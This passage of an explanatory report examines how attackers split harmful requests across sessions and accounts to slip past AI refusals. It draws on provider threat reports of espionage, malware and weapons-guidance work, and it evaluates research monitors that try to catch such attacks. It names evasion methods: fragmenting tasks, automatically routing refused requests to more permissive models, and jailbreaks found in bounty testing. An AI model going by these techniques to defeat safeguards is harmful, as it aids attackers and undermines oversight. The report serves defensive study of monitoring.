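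Later evidence makes the account more plausible, though most of it also comes from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 catalogued attack techniques and dozens of medium-risk attackers used at least as many. They attribute the high score to the way the group's program linked the techniques. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes spies, criminals and activists using similar methods, some of whom used attack programs that anyone can download.

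Anthropic published technical traces for many of these newer cases. It also notes that in July 2026, Microsoft described how one Russian group spied on hotel guests. Microsoft's report supports the claim that the operation took place, but outsiders depend on Anthropic's account of what Claude contributed.

### What the 2026 reports add

An Iranian case in Anthropic's September report is the closest to a real-world comparison of direct and split requests. Someone used free Claude accounts to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user split the work into fragments and spread it over later, smaller sessions. The laboratory results point in the same direction. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragmented requests, so we can't calculate how much splitting them helped.

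A group in Yemen also split its work across sessions while using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

Dividing a task did not always hide its purpose. A Russian buyer seeking goods with both civilian and military uses had Claude help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Each task looked ordinary, but the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A more careful buyer would have written those briefings without Claude.

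Switching models was common enough that one group automated it. A company that resold access to AI models had many biologists among its customers, some of whom did risky virus research. Its developers built a system that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up when the safeguards got in the way, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

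A refusal can still limit an attacker's gain if the remaining models are much weaker. Anthropic's classifiers restricted another researcher, who was planning dangerous bird flu experiments, to some of Anthropic's least capable models. Anthropic judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. The Zhipu case was less reassuring because one of the models Zhipu turned to was the other company's best.

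Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos in the operations it reports, apart from one case of distillation. This is limited evidence that the models' gates work, because the public could use Fable for only about two of the nine months the report covers (December 2025 to August 2026).

Google Cloud also describes attackers who posed as security experts to get Gemini's help in finding software flaws, much as the spies did with Claude. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google's threat-intelligence team had for the first time identified a criminal using a *zero-day* exploit (one for a flaw still unknown to the software's maker) that the team believes AI helped develop. If the team is right, AI is helping some criminals develop new attacks as well as speeding up published ones.

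### Fraudulent job applications

Some schemes consist almost entirely of requests that a model has no reason to refuse. OpenAI's February 2025 case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* describes people who used ChatGPT to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked it for résumés, cover letters, online profiles and material for invented people who could act as references. In interviews they used its answers to technical questions. Once hired, they had it write code and messages to colleagues. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts and found that the activity resembled a scheme that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea.

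In a June follow-up under the same title, OpenAI reported that similar groups had begun to generate the résumés automatically, matching each one to a job advertisement. The groups also looked for people in the United States to receive company laptops that someone abroad could operate.

A few of the requests were suspicious in themselves, such as those for excuses to avoid video calls and ways to disguise a laptop's location. Most were ordinary, such as requests for help with cover letters, which ChatGPT gives honest applicants every day. These letters were fraudulent because they were written for applicants using false names.

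The scheme resembles a decomposition attack, but it did not need a gated capability. Many free models can write a good résumé, so the scheme does not meet Sun and colleagues' condition that the attacker could not do the task without the gated service. The model mainly provided volume and fluent English. OpenAI could not determine how many applications succeeded, but it learned a lot about the scheme because the group had used ChatGPT at almost every step.

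### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT a series of questions in the preceding days. According to Fortune (2025), he asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

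Sheriff Kevin McMahill said there was "clear evidence" that ChatGPT had helped the attacker plan the Cybertruck explosion. The News International reported that he called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) found experts divided on whether ChatGPT's role should raise safety concerns.

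The questions show that Livelsberger used ChatGPT, but not that it gave him any uplift. Shops, hunters and hobbyists need to know the same laws and ammunition speeds, and a web search would probably have answered most of the questions. He also had years of military experience. To establish uplift, investigators would have to identify an answer that he could not easily have found elsewhere and that changed what he did. None of the published questions obviously led to such an answer, though ChatGPT may have saved him some time.

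It is also unclear whether this was an attack on ChatGPT's gates. There is no published evidence that ChatGPT had refused him or that he split up his questions to hide their purpose. People normally ask a chatbot one question after another, so the sequence alone is not evidence of an attack. To stop him, a gate would have had to block questions about what the law allows, or detect a plan from a handful of them.

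### What the records miss

Published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers and clumsy attempts to split up requests. Each of these records exists because something went wrong for the attacker. Talos's subjects left their files exposed, the attackers Anthropic and OpenAI described were caught, and police searched Livelsberger's devices after his death. Someone who asked harmless questions under several names, combined the answers on paper and made no mistakes would not appear in these records.

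People who give up are also missing from the logs that researchers recover. Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with an attack. Seventy stop at the first refusal, and 24 of the other 30 eventually get what they want, so the success rate is 24%. But the 70 who stopped leave only a line or two each in the logs, and may never set up a server for researchers to find. If researchers recover only the logs of the 30 who persisted, the success rate will look like 80%, and the gates will seem almost useless.

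A provider's own records can mislead in the opposite direction, by making it look as if the gate stopped an attack that continued elsewhere. When the Spanish speaker Talos described moved to an uncensored model, the first provider's log would have ended in refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that it saw only a small portion of the job scheme, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can observe only the use of Claude. Companies can share information about an attacker, but they receive no data from a model running on the attacker's own computer.

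Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year attackers would run their models locally, ending this kind of visibility. That has only partly happened. Most of the attackers Talos studied in 2026 still used commercial models. But a surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude's help for Mali's intelligence service runs entirely on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

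Trends in these reports are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also selected the 832 accounts from a larger set because these had enough detail to classify. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable and novel rather than typical. A provider could give a clearer picture by publishing how many accounts it investigated, how many requests it refused and what a random sample of the rest contained.

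## Can a provider detect an attack spread over many requests?

A provider can catch many of these attacks if it can tell which requests belong together. *Stateful monitoring* means judging a user's requests together over time instead of one at a time. Published stateful monitors beat ordinary filters, but they still miss many attacks and flag innocent users. They also lose most of their value when an attacker spreads requests across accounts that the provider cannot link.

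### Why checking one request at a time falls short

Brown and colleagues tested how well a filter recognises the pieces of a split request. They used a small model to split both the biology questions they had written for safety-trained models to refuse and WMDP questions, which models answer freely. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 at distinguishing the pieces of refused questions from the pieces of permitted ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

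This score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. A classifier rates how suspicious each request is, and the operator blocks every request rated above some threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful requests caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly blocked, at every threshold.

The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one, and the harmful request scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75.

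Llama Guard did better on jailbreak prompts, with an AUC of 0.71. Brown and colleagues then trained it on a fifth of the prompts, which raised the AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for split requests. This test is easier than real use, because a provider will rarely have examples of the exact attack it faces.

More training cannot close the whole gap. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work that their attacks requested. Five of the eight scoring methods they tried distinguished such work from unrelated traffic with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99. But when the methods had to distinguish an attacker's request from a harmless request for the same thing, their AUCs fell to between 0.49 and 0.54. Several methods had seemed almost perfect at this until the researchers noticed and removed the stock wording that began every harmless request.

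### Reading the whole conversation

Anthropic's current approach widens the view from one message to one conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that checks each answer as the model writes it:

1. A *probe*, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, scores the exchange. It costs almost nothing because the model produces that activity anyway.
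2. If the score is high, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the answer, together with the conversation that led to it.
3. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the total is too high.

Anthropic's earlier system checked prompts and answers separately, so an answer could pass if its meaning was clear only alongside the question. The new system checks them together, which also makes it better at spotting a forbidden request scattered through a long message.

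Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version of these classifiers. The probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive second stage. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a version that ran one large classifier on all traffic.

Hired attackers made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, which let them answer more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in substantial detail. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is the lowest rate of serious weaknesses of any system they tested, but the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn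 up about 3.7 serious weaknesses, and would turn up one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The view still ends with the conversation, so this system cannot connect requests from separate sessions.

### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

A provider could look beyond one session by showing a classifier the user's last few dozen requests. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful. It failed when most were harmless, because newer requests replaced the revealing ones in the set the classifier saw.

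Their alternative chooses which requests to keep based on how suspicious they are rather than when they were made. A classifier scores every request a user makes, and the system stores up to 30 with the highest scores. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored ones together and decides whether the user seems to be pursuing something harmful. If so, the system refuses that user's further requests.

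The benefit was greater with the larger model. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, a small model, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the much larger Llama 3 70B, presumably because a larger model is better at working out what a set of fragments has in common. But the histories were random mixtures of 10 to 400 test prompts, so the scores may not carry over to real use.

Precision, the share of flagged users who are attackers, still fell as innocent requests outnumbered harmful ones. The buffer also depends on the pieces of an attack looking at least slightly suspicious. A question about battery chemistry might score so low that the system never stores it, even if its answer supplies the last part the attacker needs.

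### Keeping a list of parts

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, avoids that problem by recording what a user has obtained, even if the request looked innocent. Experts first list the components each forbidden task requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's side of the conversation and marks which components the answers supplied. Magnet adds these to the user's record and flags the user when the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one task.

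Suppose the chatbot's owner wants to know when someone has nearly everything needed to build a robot. The list has six parts (motor, battery, wheels, sensor, frame and control program), and the owner sets the threshold at five.

| Session | What the answers supplied | Parts on record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motor size | Motor (1 of 6) |
| 2 | A soup recipe | Motor (1 of 6) |
| 3 | The same motor size again | Motor (1 of 6) |
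| 4 | Battery type and wheel size | Motor, battery, wheels (3 of 6) |
| 5 | Sensor calibration | Motor, battery, wheels, sensor (4 of 6) |
| 6 | The same battery type again | Motor, battery, wheels, sensor (4 of 6) |
| 7 | Frame dimensions | Motor, battery, wheels, sensor, frame (5 of 6): flag |

A computer can store the record as six digits, each a one or a zero. Session 1 produces 100000 and session 4 produces 011000. Combining them with a logical OR, which puts a one wherever either string has a one, gives 111000. A repeated part or a soup recipe doesn't change the record, and no later session can erase a part. Refusals don't change it either, because only answers are recorded, not requests.

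Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on a balanced set of 336 scenarios. The first judged each session separately. The second, a "compression" detector, picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history and judged them together, much like Brown and colleagues' buffer. *Recall* is the share of attacks a detector catches, and *F1* combines recall and precision. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, the published percentages exactly match the counts in the table.

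| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Attacks caught (of 168) | False alarms (of 168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions made a large difference. Magnet and compression performed about the same. One caught five more attacks than the other and raised one fewer false alarm, but that gap could easily be luck.

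Adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the detectors in Isak and Dressman's test, although they argue that such sessions will drown out the signal in a compressed history. Copying one session's messages 25 times did more damage, reducing recall from 59% to 43% for compression and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

Magnet's permanent record creates a problem that a short test would not reveal. A student who asks about motors in the first year of a degree and sensors in the third will also slowly fill in the list, without ever planning to build a robot. A provider could let old entries expire, but would then miss patient attackers.

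### Finding earlier requests with the same purpose

Liao and colleagues' system, which does not need a list of parts, searches stored past requests for those that seem to serve the same goal as the new one. It then asks a language model what task the requests support together and whether that task is harmful.

The search is the hard part, because ordinary search tools match texts by subject. They represent each text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers, with texts on similar subjects placed close together. They would match a question about motor torque with other questions about motors, but not with one about battery chemistry, even if both came from the same task. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small embedding model on groups of questions from the same task, to place them close together even when their subjects differed.

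On reworded questions, the model's first ten results contained 64.9% of the related questions, compared with 58.8% for the best competing model, which was more than 25 times as large. The retrieved requests made the second step much more effective. Qwen3-8B caught 52.1% of the harmful cases when it judged a request alongside one retrieved request and 74.1% with five, while precision stayed at about 91%. The larger Qwen3-14B flagged requests less readily and caught only 58.5% with five.

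They also hid the test questions among 50,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The top search result came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% after they added requests that resembled the test questions but served other purposes, so lookalikes mattered more than the volume of unrelated traffic. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models ranked a related request first for 88% to 96% of harmless questions but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones.

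In the experiment, the search could match each test question to any other question from its task, including those an attacker would send later. A real monitor could search only the questions already sent. It would have nothing to retrieve when the first question arrived and little when the second did, so it would do worst early in an attack. Liao and colleagues present the method as a way to decide which cases to examine more closely, not as a finished defence.

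### Looking across accounts

A monitor can also compare requests from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one for AI agents that do programming work:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score, based on its own conversation.
2. The system computes an embedding of the request and adds it to the nearest *cluster*, a group of similar requests that may come from many accounts.
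3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious members. When their scores add up to enough, or when a single request looks suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

Comparing a new request with the centre of each cluster is much faster than comparing it with every past request. About 99% of traffic therefore had almost no extra delay.

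The researchers hid attacks on practice security challenges among ordinary programming and web-browsing sessions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so an attacker might have obtained several pieces by then.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
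| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that its advantage persists but shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. That shrinkage is not visible in these four results, but both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more traffic to search.

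Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its workings. They found that it could split one attack across several clusters, and that it kept ambiguous cases in memory for too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers reduced both faults in the final version. The monitor was also unexpectedly good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people who attempt them tend to reuse variations of the same prompt across accounts.

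### Why rare attackers cause so many false alarms

All these tests contained a far higher proportion of attackers than a real service would. Suppose 100 of a provider's million users are attackers, and its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Attackers | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

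Only about one flagged user in 112 is an attacker, because the 1% of innocent users who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the attackers. To make half of its flags correct, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%.

Magnet's results include six false alarms among 168 harmless histories, a rate of 3.6%. At that rate, the million users would produce about 35,700 false alarms for 75 attackers caught, and precision would fall from 95.5% to about 0.2%.

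An AUC does not depend on how common attackers are, so it does not reflect this problem at all. If the suspicion scores of attackers and innocent users followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with Brown and colleagues' best AUC of 0.86 would catch only about 21% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent users.

False alarms also accumulate. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations at the higher traffic level. If interruptions were independent, a user who held 50 harmless conversations would have a 52% chance of at least one. In practice, the interruptions probably fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as security engineers.

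A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a closer review keeps 90% of the flagged attackers and clears 99% of the innocent users, 81 attackers and about 100 innocent users remain. This is why several of these systems use a first stage that takes little compute and a more careful second one. However, the calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, and an ambiguous request may well cause errors in both.

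The right response to a flag also depends on these numbers. Reviewing 10,000 cases more closely may be reasonable, but closing 10,000 accounts to stop 90 attackers would be hard to justify.

### When the provider cannot link the accounts

A monitor that groups requests by user fails if one person's requests appear to come from several people. It can also mistake several people for one. If six students share an internet address and each asks about one part of a robot, a monitor that treats the address as one person will combine their requests into what looks like one person's complete project.

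Sun and colleagues worked out what the best possible monitor could do in this situation. They assumed it had the full history of requests, every link between accounts that the service could establish, and perfect knowledge of which component each answer supplies. The only thing it didn't know was who would combine the answers.

If the attacker gets a single attempt, the provider's ability to detect it depends on whether innocent users return under accounts the provider recognises. If they do, an unfamiliar account is itself a warning sign. In one calculation, the provider could then stop every attack while blocking only about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same components. That share rose to 17.5% when innocent users also appeared under unfamiliar accounts each time.

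Even the favourable case no longer holds once the attacker can retry. The attacker learns from each decision what gets through, but the defender never learns whether a block was correct. Sun and colleagues prove that for any low limit on false blocks, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as retries increase.

Practical defences did worse than the imaginary one. The researchers allowed each to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same components and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The 0.5% limit is ten times the share that Anthropic's classifiers flagged. On the main set of tasks, the best practical defence within these limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt.

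One of the defences was adapted from *TwinGate* (2026), a system for traffic that a provider cannot trace to accounts. It matches requests by their apparent purpose, whoever sent them. *TwinGate* reports substantially better performance than earlier defences, but the adapted version blocked nothing within Sun and colleagues' limits. The results differ partly because the two papers define success differently. *TwinGate* looks for requests that share a purpose, while Sun and colleagues ask whether one party obtained every component.

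For comparison, a monitor that was told who receives the answers stopped every attack with no false blocks. The difficulty therefore lies in getting that information, which a better language model would not supply. These results come from constructed traffic, because public data does not show who pools answers, so they do not measure how common such attacks are. They also cover attackers whose accounts cannot be linked, whereas Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor did well partly because its attackers left similar traces in different accounts.

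Detection also has gaps unrelated to accounts. If someone asks one company about motors and another about batteries, neither company has the complete record, and they could assemble it only by sharing customer information. Magnet cannot detect a task that no expert has broken into components. No provider can monitor a model that runs on a person's own computer.

### What providers run today

Anthropic checks conversations as they happen and analyzes them afterwards. Its account of Fable 5's safeguards lists refusal training, classifiers and retroactive analysis of "patterns of misuse", which is a kind of stateful monitoring. The account does not describe how the company groups requests or how often the analysis finds an attack. The 2025 espionage investigation shows that Anthropic can connect separate sessions after the fact, though the espionage operation was unusually large and fast.

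A provider can review past requests only if it has kept records of them. For its Mythos-class models, Anthropic deletes customers' data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The 30-day retention applies even to organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and get logs of who has accessed their data. Consumers who let Anthropic train models on their conversations accept a five-year retention period, but training is a separate purpose from monitoring.

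OpenAI adjusts its gates to what it knows about the customer. For GPT-5.5, it described three levels: standard safeguards for everyone, more precise ones for verified defenders, and a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work. At the most permissive level, OpenAI requires stronger verification and account controls, monitors users for misuse, and limits the uses it approves. Organisations can confirm that their staff use phishing-resistant logins, which make it harder for an outsider to take over a trusted account.

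### Identity checks and their costs

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable links between accounts or a real barrier to opening new ones. An identity check can supply both. It can also help innocent users. A verified security engineer may get answers that the gate would block for an unverified user, and someone wrongly flagged gets a way to appeal.

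Anthropic introduced checks for appeals in 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the company may ask for a scan of a passport or driver's licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesperson said this applies only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks. Users have criticised Persona's data retention and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic.

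Base rates matter for identity checks too. If the provider in the earlier example asked everyone it flagged for identification, 9,999 innocent people would have to submit a passport and a face scan or lose their accounts. The provider would be doing this to check 90 attackers, some of whom would probably pass.

Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, objects in principle to identity gates, which check who users are before granting access and then monitor what they do. For the most powerful access, these gates also involve the government. Avis fears that voluntary checks will become compulsory for everyone. Avis also thinks a register of AI users would have been no more effective in a recent series of break-ins at South Korean banks, where the suspect had used Claude Code alongside a free hacking tool. The security firm CrowdStrike traced the suspect through files the suspect had left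 exposed online.

The bank case is a weak test of that claim because the attacker was careless, and a careful one would have left no such files. The case also concerns finding a culprit after the damage, whereas a monitor needs to know which accounts belong together while there is still time to refuse their requests. Avis's point about the free tool is stronger, because no identity check at Anthropic or OpenAI could have kept the attacker from using it.

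Data retention involves a similar trade-off. A monitor can compare a request only with records that still exist, but stored questions would reveal users' medical worries, legal trouble and trade secrets, and would attract thieves. Liao and colleagues name consent, retention and access control as unsolved problems for their own design. A record like Magnet's could be less intrusive, since it needs only a one or a zero for each component and the provider could delete the conversations. But a list of the dangerous things a person may have learned is still sensitive, and a wrong entry would be hard to challenge once the conversation behind it was deleted.

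Vetting is also easier for some legitimate researchers than for others. A large firm has the documents and staff to apply for access, but an independent researcher may have neither, and Anthropic's penetration-testing tier excludes individuals. The programme's data-retention requirement could also rule out a researcher who has promised a client confidentiality, though Anthropic has let organisations turn on retention in a separate workspace and keep their other work out of it.

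Some measures link accounts without asking users for a passport. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details or device characteristics, which are harder to multiply than user names but still let a provider track people. Sun and colleagues also mention rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials, which could let someone prove they hold only one account without revealing who they are. A provider can also restrict an agent's actions, for example by letting it test software only in an isolated environment or only on systems the user has shown permission to test.

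On this evidence, identity checks are easiest to justify for a few capabilities that weaker or free models cannot match, since an attacker cannot get them elsewhere. Without a check, honest users who ask for these capabilities would usually get a refusal. Requiring identification from every chatbot user would collect far more personal data, mostly to guard answers that people can already get without identifying themselves.
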